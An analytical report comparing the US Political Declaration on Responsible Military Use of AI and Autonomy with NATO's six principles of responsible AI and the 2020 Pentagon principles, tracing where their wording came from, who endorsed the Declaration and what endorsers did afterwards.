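# The Political Declaration on Military AI and NATO's Principles of Responsible Use

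## What the Declaration and NATO's AI strategy are

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page statement of good practice for armed forces that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Any state may endorse it, and endorsement creates no legal obligation. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has its own six Principles of Responsible Use. Its member states, the Allies, adopted them in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy and kept them when they revised the strategy in July 2024. Both texts resemble the five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020.

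A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), described the Declaration as "internationalizing" the Pentagon's and NATO's texts. If that is right, countries outside NATO may have adopted rules that the Allies worked out among themselves. Whether they did depends partly on what kind of document each text is and how far it binds anyone.

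### The Pentagon principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended a set of AI principles to the US defence secretary, Mark Esper. The board had spent 15 months consulting experts in industry, government and universities, as well as the American public. The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. Its announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, lists them under five headings: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a page from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the US military was the first to adopt ethical principles for AI.

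The principles bind only the department. The department added them as policy to the law that already governed it (the Constitution, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, and the law of war), and a later secretary can change them. A January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, contains a section that redefines "responsible AI" in the name of "hard-nosed realism". The memorandum also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" and orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it.

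The memorandum neither repeals nor mentions the five principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the omission conspicuous. The department's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection, which may reflect only its age. So the current standing of the principles is unclear. This does not affect their importance for the later texts, which were drafted between 2020 and 2023, when the principles were plainly in force.

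### NATO's 2021 strategy

According to NATO, its leaders agreed in London in 2019 to concentrate on seven emerging technologies, including AI. Some of the source material for the AI strategy appears in a November 2020 article by the deputy head of the alliance's innovation unit. The article pointed to principles that some Allied governments had already published, and to 11 guiding principles from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, as a baseline for consultations among Allies (NATO, 2020). It does not name the Pentagon's principles, but it gives lawfulness, responsibility, reliability and governability as examples of national commitments, and the last three were all on the Pentagon's list.

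American officials were also promoting their approach abroad by then. Two months before NATO had an AI strategy, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) reported that the Pentagon was using "responsible AI" as its framework for collaboration with allies and partners.

Allied defence ministers agreed NATO's AI strategy on 21 October 2021, according to NATO (2021). Only a summary is public. The six principles are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. In the summary, NATO attributes them to "Allied approaches" and to relevant work in international forums. This is consistent with a large American contribution but does not show how much the United States contributed.

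"Allies and NATO" commit to making the AI applications they develop, or consider for deployment, conform to the principles at every stage of the applications' lifecycles. NATO here means the organisation itself, with its own commands, agencies and staff. The Allies are the member governments, which own most of the forces and buy most of the weapons. The principles are a baseline for the Allies, and the summary acknowledges that some already had national principles.

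NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, going by the date on the board's founding summary (NATO, 2022), to help put the principles into practice. NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the board's certification standard once it exists, but NATO describes member governments' use of the same tools as voluntary. An Ally that never used them would break none of the board's rules, although it would still have committed to the six principles.

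The principles cover every type of AI application, at what the strategy calls "enterprise, mission support and operational levels". NATO adopted this division from the RAND think tank in 2020. Enterprise AI runs systems such as finance and personnel, in controlled settings where a failure endangers few people. Operational AI is used in the field, for instance to control an unmanned vehicle, and its failures can be critical. Mission support falls in between and includes logistics, maintenance and intelligence applications. NATO has since treated the six principles as the common baseline for autonomous systems too.

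### The Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. At the summit, 57 government representatives, including China's, agreed on a joint call to action. The Declaration is a separate, American document that the State Department unveiled there on 16 February. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control: "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms."

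The fullest account of who wrote the Declaration comes from two Pentagon advisers, Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. They credit civilian and military staff of the Departments of Defense and State "along with allies and partners", but do not say which allies or what they contributed. Steene helped draft the Declaration, and both openly promote it, so their commentary is a better guide to what the drafters intended than to how well the text works.

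The February version contained twelve practices, and by October no state had publicly endorsed it. The revised version has ten measures, lettered A to J. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an unofficial copy, dates it to 9 November 2023. States began to endorse the declaration publicly when it was revised. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group on 1 November, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported a longer list later that month.

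States that endorse the Declaration declare their belief that states should put the ten measures into practice. They also say they will implement the measures themselves, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. They will continue discussions with one another and refine the measures or add to them. As part of their endorsement, they also undertake to promote the measures to the rest of the international community, including in other forums.

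Neither the Declaration nor NATO's strategy is law. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's obligations. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to a military's use of AI whether or not its government has endorsed anything. A state that endorses the Declaration and then does nothing may embarrass itself, but its inaction doesn't violate a treaty.

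The Declaration's scope is as wide as that of NATO's principles. "Military AI capabilities" include weapons, tools that help commanders make decisions, systems that combine intelligence data, and software for payroll, accounting and promotions. The Declaration defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. NATO's 2020 article used almost the same definition. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it.

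The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) traced Washington's preference for a non-binding text to expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. Those talks proceed by consensus, and most states taking part wanted a binding instrument, but the United States did not. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots therefore attacked the Declaration as an attempt to undermine a treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (November 2026) reported that Washington still opposed binding rules and backed voluntary guidelines.

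This account of the Declaration's origins is compatible with the one in the law journal. The Geneva talks help explain why the United States proposed a voluntary text, and the Pentagon's and NATO's principles explain where much of its content came from. Only the content is relevant to whether alliance norms spread.

### NATO's revised strategy

NATO updated its strategy in July 2024, again publishing only a summary. The six principles kept their names and are still addressed to NATO and its member states. NATO attributed the update to how fast the technology was changing, above all to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and audio.

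Most of the additions concern implementation within the alliance. Allies are to take "measurable steps" to build AI into their forces through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, the cycle in which the alliance sets capability targets for its members. The strategy also includes plans for alliance-wide AI testing, which will draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence technology. Allied test facilities need to be able to determine whether an application can be used safely and in line with the six principles.

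In 2021 NATO aimed to "lead by example". By 2024 it also had an explicit ambition to shape rules beyond its own membership. The 2024 list of desired outcomes includes a larger NATO contribution to norms and standards for responsible military AI, through work with partner countries, international organisations, industry and universities. In or near this passage, the summary mentions a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, but it nowhere mentions the Declaration, which by then had more than 50 endorsers. The full strategy may differ, but nothing public shows NATO adopting the Declaration as its own means of engaging with those outside the alliance.

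### Two kinds of commitment

NATO's principles are no more legally binding than the Declaration, and neither changes the obligations that states already have. But NATO's principles have a permanent organisation behind them, which plans forces, writes standards and has a network of test centres. A closed group of governments made the NATO commitment, and the same governments meet constantly on other business, so there are people whose job is to follow up on it.

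The Declaration has no secretariat, and its text creates no body to collect or check reports. It provides for continued discussion among endorsers. The State Department itself convened the first plenary in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Any state can join, so endorsers need not have anything in common beyond their endorsement.

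The Declaration and NATO's AI strategy both depend on the United States, though probably not to the same degree. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that Allied cohesion on military AI depended on American leadership and that the second Trump administration has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy. NATO's committees and test centres can continue even if its largest member loses interest. It is less clear who would keep the Declaration going if the United States stopped calling meetings.

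### What would count as norm export

Norm export here means that the Declaration has led a state outside NATO to adopt a rule or practice first agreed inside the alliance. This has happened only if the Declaration contains alliance wording and states outside NATO have both endorsed the Declaration and changed what they do.

Each kind of evidence can establish only one of these. Comparing the documents can show that the Declaration contains the alliance's wording, but not that anyone has acted on it. The list of endorsers shows which outside governments endorsed the Declaration, but not whether any of them needed to change anything, since a government may already follow the practices or have no AI programme to apply them to. Evidence of changed conduct has to come from the states themselves, such as a new doctrine or review procedure, and the timing has to fit.

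The Pentagon's principles are older than both NATO's and the Declaration. Steene and Jenks describe the Declaration's measure on bias as based on the Pentagon's principle but only "very similar" to NATO's. Similar wording therefore does not show that the Declaration drew on NATO's principles, since both may have drawn on the Pentagon's.

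## What the texts share and where they differ

Each of NATO's six principles has a counterpart in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, although the match is sometimes loose. NATO wrote its principles as short definitions under headings, while the Declaration covers largely the same subjects as a list of practices that a defence ministry could assign to someone. The table compares NATO's principles with the closest parts of the November 2023 text and the Pentagon principles of 2020.

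| NATO principle | Closest parts of the Declaration | Pentagon principle | Main difference between NATO and the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Preamble, B | None | Only NATO names national law and human rights law; only B has legal reviews |
| Responsibility and accountability | Preamble, C, E | Responsible | Only the Declaration calls for oversight by senior officials |
| Explainability and traceability | F, partly G | Traceable | NATO's principle covers the application itself; F covers how it was developed |
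| Reliability | H, I | Reliable | NATO adds certification; I adds checks on systems that keep learning |
| Governability | H, J | Governable | Only NATO requires "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Bias mitigation | D | Equitable | NATO also names data sets |

Under Measure A, states ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the other measures. The table omits Measure A because it has no subject of its own.

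### The six principles

NATO commits the Allies to follow national and international law, including international humanitarian law and, "as applicable", human rights law. The Declaration refers to "applicable international law" and names only international humanitarian law. A state's human rights obligations apply whether or not the Declaration lists them, and human rights law sometimes covers matters that humanitarian law does not. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, notes that humanitarian law does not deal with the safety of a military's own personnel, while courts have indicated that a state may breach soldiers' right to life if inadequate equipment contributes to their deaths. An unsafe AI system could raise the same issue.

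Measure B is more practical than NATO's principle. It gives legal reviews as an example of how to ensure compliance and also recommends that states consider using AI to protect civilians better. Steene and Jenks take this to mean protection beyond what the law requires.

NATO's accountability principle is that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Under the Declaration, military use of AI "needs to be accountable", commanders should use it within a responsible human chain of command, and relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care". The Declaration has no direct equivalent of the Pentagon's statement that its personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Liivoja, a law professor who compared seven sets of principles, found that none of them defined accountability or responsibility. Liivoja also thinks that references to "appropriate" judgment or involvement raise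 as many questions as they answer.

The Declaration's Measure C has no counterpart in NATO's principles. It requires senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", which include some weapons. Steene and Jenks give a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons as an example of such oversight. With some exceptions, the directive requires senior officials to review these weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

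On explainability and traceability, NATO wants AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Under the Declaration's narrower Measure F, a state's own defence personnel must be able to examine and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks make clear that the measure gives outsiders no such access.

Under measure G of the Declaration, people who use a system or approve its use need enough training to know what it can and can't do. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without thinking. NATO's principles don't require training or mention automation bias.

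The texts are closest on reliability. In both, AI systems should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested throughout their lives. NATO adds certification procedures. Under the Declaration's Measure I, states should also ensure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that learn or update themselves after deployment. NATO's reference to the "entire life cycle" could be read to include the same duty, but NATO does not state it explicitly.

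Governability means being able to detect unintended behaviour and to intervene, if necessary by switching the system off. Liivoja gives the example of a system that tends to cause friendly fire. It might be lawful, because no rule of humanitarian law protects soldiers from friendly fire, but it would still be a governability problem. NATO also requires applications to allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction". The Declaration's measures on care and training overlap with this requirement, but they apply to the people around the system, whereas NATO's requirement also covers the system's design.

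Measure D, on bias, is almost identical to NATO's principle, and both cover only unintended bias. Steene and Jenks explain that some bias is deliberate, since a military might design a promotions tool to favour air defence officers or people with language skills. They add that the drafters chose "minimize" because nobody could eliminate unintended bias.

### From the February text to the November text

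Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the Declaration's February 2023 version. Ten became measures A to J, and another, on continued discussion among endorsing states, moved to the list of pledges at the end. The drafters removed only part of that commitment, a sentence asking states to discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI, although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, describes the commitment as abandoned.

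The drafters entirely removed the remaining practice, which called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the same commitment in a 2022 working paper, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025). *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (Depp, 2023) also found the language very close to that of the Pentagon's latest Nuclear Posture Review.

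Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributes the removal to many of the endorsing states, without naming them. According to Depp, they thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise the weapons. Depp expected the omission to have little effect on American policy, which already included human control.

The nuclear passage matters for the question of norm export because it has the clearest record of prior agreement among several Allies of anything in the February version. Three nuclear-armed Allies made that agreement outside NATO, whose own principles do not mention nuclear weapons. Even though these Allies already shared the commitment, it was dropped during negotiations with a wider group.

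Measure A also changed in a way that is relevant to norm export. In February, states were to "adopt, publish, and implement principles" for their armed forces, which a government could have done by writing its own. In November, they were to adopt and implement "these principles". The revision dropped publication from this measure but left less room for a state to substitute a national list.

Some of the other changes weakened the text. Steps to ensure legality had to be "effective" in February but only "appropriate" in November. Senior officials no longer had to oversee "all" high-consequence AI. The measure on care no longer mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the training measure still refers to "context-informed judgments". But the drafters added the sentence on protecting civilians, the requirement that development be transparent to defence personnel, and the reference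 to automation bias. Depp attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words as the United States sought other countries' agreement.

### Testing where the wording came from

NATO and the Declaration may both have drawn on the Pentagon principles, so the informative cases are those where NATO's principles differ from the Pentagon's. *A Closer Look*, a post by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, contains the full wording of the five Pentagon principles, which the next table compares with the later texts.

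| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing bias | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" |
| What to test besides safety and security | effectiveness | robustness | effectiveness | effectiveness |
| Scrutiny of development | transparent and auditable | transparent, no mention of audit | auditable | transparent and auditable |
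| When to intervene | systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior" | "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour" | systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior" | "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior" |

In all four rows, the February version is closer to the Pentagon's text than to NATO's. The Declaration's "effectiveness" and "auditable" are both the Pentagon's terms. NATO's lack of an audit requirement is partly a difference in wording, since its explainability principle includes "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms", and NATO recommends security audits elsewhere in the 2021 summary. But the Declaration's wording still indicates that the American drafters were working from the Pentagon's text.

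The November revision brought measures D and J of the Declaration closer to NATO's wording. In measure D, "proactive" replaced "deliberate", as in NATO's text. For measure J, the Pentagon had called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, while NATO had called for the ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation". The revised measure has a structure similar to NATO's. It calls for the ability "to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" the system, followed by the same clause that NATO used.

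This is the best textual evidence that NATO's principles had some independent influence. Allied governments had already agreed to NATO's wording and had an obvious reason to suggest it again. However, no public drafting record shows who proposed either change. "Proactive" is a common word in policy documents, and negotiators often soften a requirement by turning it into an example. The resemblance in measure J is less likely to be a coincidence, but it is more in phrasing than in substance.

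The revision did not consistently bring the Declaration closer to NATO's wording. The drafters removed a phrase about levels of human judgment from the measure on care. That phrase was close to NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which NATO had taken unchanged from the Pentagon.

Steene and Jenks published their commentary after the revision, when measure D already had NATO's adjective, but they still trace the measure to the Pentagon's principle. They may have been describing where the measure began, not how it got its final wording. Their other examples of policy are also American, including the Pentagon's law of war programme and its 2022 plan for responsible AI. As Pentagon advisers, they would naturally cite the documents they knew best, so their citations are only modest additional evidence of American origins.

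### Common ancestry

NATO's text borrows heavily from the Pentagon's. Besides the phrase on judgment and care, the two share most of their wording on well-defined uses, lifecycle testing and unintended consequences. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* calls them "substantially similar". NATO attributes its principles to "Allied approaches", which is compatible with a Pentagon source. In August 2021, two months before NATO announced its principles, Stanley-Lockman found that no country other than the United States had adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. Many allies were trying to emulate the American approach or distinguish their own from it.

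Christie (2022), in *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, writes that NATO's principles "build on emerging national commitments". In 2020, Christie was the liaison between NATO's innovation unit and the staff of a US commission on AI, and so had some direct knowledge of their exchange. The plural "commitments" suggests other Allies contributed too. France, for instance, had published a military AI strategy in 2019 that called for robust, trustworthy systems under human responsibility.

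NATO also had priorities that the Pentagon's list did not reflect. Its science and technology organisation was already interested in explainability, according to Stanley-Lockman, and NATO made lawfulness a separate principle. But where NATO's text differs from the Pentagon's final list, the source is not always European. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the 2019 proposal on which the Pentagon based its list, had "safety, security, and robustness" where the Pentagon later chose "effectiveness". NATO's "robustness" could therefore have come from Washington, Paris or general technical usage.

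The same proposal shows that partner countries also influenced the American principles. Their representatives took part in the working group that helped the board develop them, although the Pentagon had the final say over its own text.

Some ideas that the two texts share came from elsewhere. Liivoja's comparison includes the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the UN expert group completed in 2019. These contain almost the same phrase about a responsible human chain of command as the Declaration, discuss human-machine interaction, which NATO later included under governability, and affirm that humanitarian law continues to apply. The Declaration therefore need not have taken lawfulness from NATO, even though both address it and the Pentagon's five principles do not. Liivoja finds lawfulness in every multinational text in the comparison but not as a separate principle in the American,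 British or Singaporean lists.

Singapore, which is not an Ally, prepared preliminary principles for military AI in March 2021. Liivoja finds that their terminology mirrors the American, British and NATO texts, but Singapore cannot have borrowed it from the finished NATO principles, which the alliance adopted seven months later. The United States had its own ways of discussing military AI with countries outside the alliance. In May 2021, Singapore joined one of them, the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon had started in 2020 for Allies and other partners.

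The two texts' shared roots in US policy therefore explain the Declaration's wording better than borrowing from NATO does. Those roots account for nearly everything in the February version and most of what the Declaration and NATO's principles have in common. NATO may have supplied a few phrases in November, and the UN talks contributed language that came from neither the Pentagon nor NATO. The law journal fairly describes the Declaration's content as "internationalizing" both earlier texts, but the February version contains little that must have come from NATO.

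Two militaries could use identical wording and still mean different things by "appropriate". Depp regarded the February version's broad wording as a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. Broad wording also makes agreement weak evidence of influence, since a government may endorse it because it expects to change very little. In 2024 Depp made the related point that an agreement among states that already hold the same view merely records an existing norm.

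### NATO's 2024 additions

NATO could have borrowed from the Declaration in turn when it revised its strategy, but the public summary does not mention the Declaration and gives no indication that NATO did so. NATO lists the six principles by name without redefining them, and the summary does not cover senior-level oversight, automation bias or systems that continue learning after deployment.

The additions in NATO's revised strategy mostly reflect the alliance's own concerns. The strategy distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from general-purpose models. It identifies new problems, including a possible shortage of good public training data, the energy that large models consume and the difficulty of using civilian products in military settings. It also raises the issue of accountability when people and machines work together. This is close to the concern behind measure G,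 but the strategy proposes no specific training.

NATO wants access to specialised laboratories and controlled trial environments, and plans common recommendations on testing and certification. It also intends standards, assessment templates and review processes to help Allies apply the principles. The Declaration also calls for rigorous testing, but lets each state decide how to do it.

NATO also gives more attention to hostile uses of AI. Its 2021 strategy covered malicious use, interference with Allied systems and disinformation. The 2024 version adds that AI-enabled information operations could affect elections or demoralise armed forces, and it also covers technology-facilitated gender-based violence. The Declaration has no equivalent, because its measures concern only how endorsing states develop and use their own military AI.

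In its work on norms, NATO intends to use its "convening power" and to cooperate with "like-minded" partners on adopting AI and reducing its risks. Its science programme will support joint research with partner countries. NATO's preference for like-minded partners implies a narrower audience than the Declaration's.

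## Which endorsers belong to NATO and which do not

Almost every NATO member has endorsed the Declaration, compared with about one in six other UN member states. NATO members made up just over half of the 58 endorsers at the end of 2024, a smaller share than a year earlier. Only the endorsers outside NATO are relevant to whether the alliance's norms have spread beyond its members.

### How the list grew

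Accounts of the number of original endorsers differ by one. Steene and Jenks report that Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, while Depp counts 31 original signatories. The headline of CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023) also gives a total of 31. The difference may come from whether a count includes the United States as an endorser of its own text.

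The State Department's 13 November announcement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists 45 governments besides the United States, for a total of 46. The total was 51 by January 2024, according to Pentagon official Michael Horowitz in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024).

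Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) put the number of endorsers at 53 shortly before the first plenary in March. Akin Gump gives 54 for the plenary. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give 58 for the end of December 2024 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

Fourteen or 15 states joined in the first twelve days, eight in the next four months and only four over the rest of 2024. No later total appears to be public. The United States has probably stopped recruiting endorsers. CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration, and Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the United States declined to sign the REAIM summit's own declaration in February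 2026.

### The overlap with NATO

NATO had 31 members in November 2023. The State Department's list of endorsers names 28 of them, and the United States brings the total to 29. Norway and Poland are not on the list.

Sweden was also on the list, but it was still waiting to join NATO, which it did in March 2024. Its accession raised the number of Allied endorsers to 30 without any new endorsements. The table shows the November list with and without Sweden as an Ally, followed by the two extremes for the end of 2024.

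| List and membership | Allies that endorsed | Share of NATO | Share of endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Sweden outside NATO | 29 | 29 ÷ 31 = 94% | 29 ÷ 46 = 63% |
| November 2023 list, Sweden counted as an Ally | 30 | 30 ÷ 32 = 94% | 30 ÷ 46 = 65% |
| End of 2024, if Norway and Poland had not joined | 30 | 30 ÷ 32 = 94% | 30 ÷ 58 = 52% |
| End of 2024, if both had joined | 32 | 32 ÷ 32 = 100% | 32 ÷ 58 = 55% |

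The figures for 2024 are a range because Palayer and Bruun give a total of 58 endorsers without naming them. The figures are also based on the assumption that no state withdrew and that the 58 include the United States. If the 58 do not include it, the Allies' share of endorsers is about one percentage point lower.

Norway had not endorsed the Declaration by 26 March 2024, when Depp called it an important Ally and urged Washington to make it a priority. It is unclear whether Norway or Poland joined later that year. Either way, nearly all NATO members supported the Declaration.

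The list of endorsers grew by 12 states between November 2023 and the end of 2024. Since only two Allies were missing, at least ten of the new endorsers came from outside NATO, which lowered the Allies' share.

The 26 to 28 non-NATO endorsers on the final list are a small share of the countries outside the alliance. Excluding Kosovo, which is not a UN member, they are 25 to 27 of the 161 UN member states outside NATO, or 16 to 17 per cent.

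### Endorsers outside the alliance

The November list and later reports identify 23 of these non-members. Among the later endorsers, Breaking Defense named Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine, and Depp named the Dominican Republic. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), which relied on archived web pages, added Ethiopia, Israel and Panama.

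| Tie to NATO | Endorsed by 13 November 2023 | Endorsed later |
|---|---|---|
| EU members | Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta | None named |
| Formal NATO partners outside the EU | Armenia, Australia, Georgia, Japan, Morocco, South Korea | Bahrain, Israel, New Zealand, Ukraine |
| Neither | Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, San Marino, Singapore | Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, Panama |

A formal partner belongs to one of NATO's cooperation programmes, which offer consultation, training and joint exercises but no promise of defence. Some partners are closer to NATO than others. Ukraine and Georgia have sought membership and Japan works with the alliance on several technologies, while Bahrain's partnership is more limited. Of the four EU members in the table, all but Cyprus are also NATO partners. By November 2023 every EU member except Poland had endorsed the Declaration.

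Kosovo and Singapore, two of the nine states with neither tie, have links to the alliance or its members that the table does not show. A NATO-led force has been in Kosovo since 1999, and Singapore belonged to the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense.

The remaining seven endorsers are the Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Panama and San Marino. They are the least likely to have encountered NATO's norms in some other way, so a change in their conduct would be the best evidence that the declaration spreads those norms. But they probably have little military AI to apply the measures to. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the meetings would help less wealthy countries to "get ahead of the issue" before they invested. If these seven have yet to invest, any effect on their armed forces may take years to appear.

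### Who stayed out

As of March 2024, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries had not endorsed the declaration, according to Breaking Defense. Fox News also listed Brazil and Saudi Arabia as non-endorsers. Depp noted that Pakistan had not signed and urged Washington to recruit the Philippines, where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems.

Israel was also on these lists of absentees, but it had endorsed the declaration by October. Only four states joined between the plenary and the end of the year, so at most three of the other absentees can have endorsed it in that period.

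The endorsers include four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other five had not endorsed the declaration as of March 2024.

China's absence drew the most comment. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cites analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. China's earlier support for the call to action at the first REAIM summit fits this view.

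### Two other texts of 2024

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that 63 states supported, five more than had endorsed the Declaration by the end of that year. Like the Declaration, the Blueprint is non-binding. It lists 20 actions and addresses some of the same topics, including human responsibility and the ability to explain and trace what an AI system produces.

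According to Palayer and Bruun, the summit text had supporters from every continent. China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not support the text, and the hosts had not invited Russia. American authorship therefore can't be the whole reason China and India stayed out of the Declaration, since they also turned down this text, which came from a process that the Netherlands and South Korea had started.

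UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, dated 24 December 2024, won far more support than the Political Declaration, passing by 159 votes to 2. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China and India neither opposed it nor abstained.

Almost three times as many states supported the resolution as endorsed the Declaration, but the resolution asks much less of governments. It affirms that existing international law applies to military AI, encourages states to keep talking and share good practices, and requests a report on their views. It does not commit anyone to train operators or test systems. The procedure also favours a high count, because UN members are asked to take a position when a resolution comes to a vote, whereas a government has to take the initiative to endorse the Declaration. The 21 states that co-sponsored the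 resolution may be a better measure of active support.

Governments that support one text do not always support another. Ethiopia endorsed the Declaration but abstained on the milder resolution, and Israel endorsed the Declaration but not the Blueprint. Russia objected to the resolution partly over process, complaining that negotiations were fragmented and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group. Governments evidently consider who is behind a text and where it was negotiated, as well as what it says.

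### How broad the coalition is

American officials presented the list of endorsers as diverse. Horowitz said in January 2024 that it was "not just the usual suspects", and a State Department official used almost the same words to Breaking Defense in March. Depp also saw "real outreach" beyond US treaty allies, to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, although more than half of the endorsers were European.

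Nearly half of the endorsers at the end of 2024 were not NATO members, and neither were most of the states that endorsed after November 2023. Two non-members, Austria and Bahrain, were among the five states chosen to lead working groups. Fourteen countries that had not endorsed the declaration sent observers to the first plenary, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

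Of the 23 known endorsers outside NATO, 14 belong to the EU or have a formal partnership with NATO. The named endorsers include only two countries in Latin America, one in Southeast Asia and none in South Asia. Palayer and Bruun describe the American aim as alignment with "like-minded states", a fair description of most of the list.

In Blaze Media's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the endorsers "a hodgepodge of nations" and pointed out that the countries whose military AI was most worrying were not among them. The "hodgepodge" complaint seems overstated, given how many of the endorsers already cooperate with one another, but his point about the missing countries is harder to answer.

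The endorsers appear to be mostly US allies and partners. Depp, who wanted the Declaration to succeed, thought it needed to win over undecided governments that would not otherwise follow its norms, especially in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Few of these governments had joined.

### What an endorsement proves

Endorsing the Declaration requires little of a government. Panama and Iceland endorsed it although neither has a standing army. Libya's internationally recognised government did too, although it did not control all the country's armed forces. A government may also endorse to please Washington. Paul Robards, an Australian defence official, told DefenseScoop that signing up to responsible military AI was part of building trust with "our partners and allies". That is a good reason to sign, but it doesn't imply that Australia had to change anything.

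The endorsers with the most military AI are also the most likely to have already had similar norms, as Singapore did, so their endorsements may reflect views they held before the Declaration.

Norway's 2023 strategy for AI in defence contains principles on lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, and control, according to Norway's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025). The control principle is similar to NATO's governability principle and calls for adequate human-machine interaction and the means to correct a system that behaves unexpectedly. Norway also requires training for operators, which is in the Declaration but not in NATO's six principles.

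Norway adopted all of this while it was not on the list of endorsers. It may have taken the training requirement from the Declaration's February version, or simply thought it sensible.

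## What states did after endorsing

Norway adopted principles much like NATO's while it was not listed as an endorser, so matching policies alone are weak evidence of the Declaration's effect. Governments' actions after endorsing are better evidence. NATO and the United States both planned follow-up work, but NATO has published little of its own, and there is almost no public record of the Declaration's follow-up after 2024.

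### NATO's Review Board

The Review Board's job is to turn the six principles into tools that people running AI projects can use, and to give Allies a place to compare practices. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO also warned the board, in its founding summary, against putting "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adopting AI "at the speed of relevance", well before the current American administration adopted speed as a slogan.

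The board's main product was to be a certification standard that set out how people should develop and check a system, rather than a score the system had to reach. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO (2023). The standard was meant for both companies and public institutions, and would cover data projects and include quality controls.

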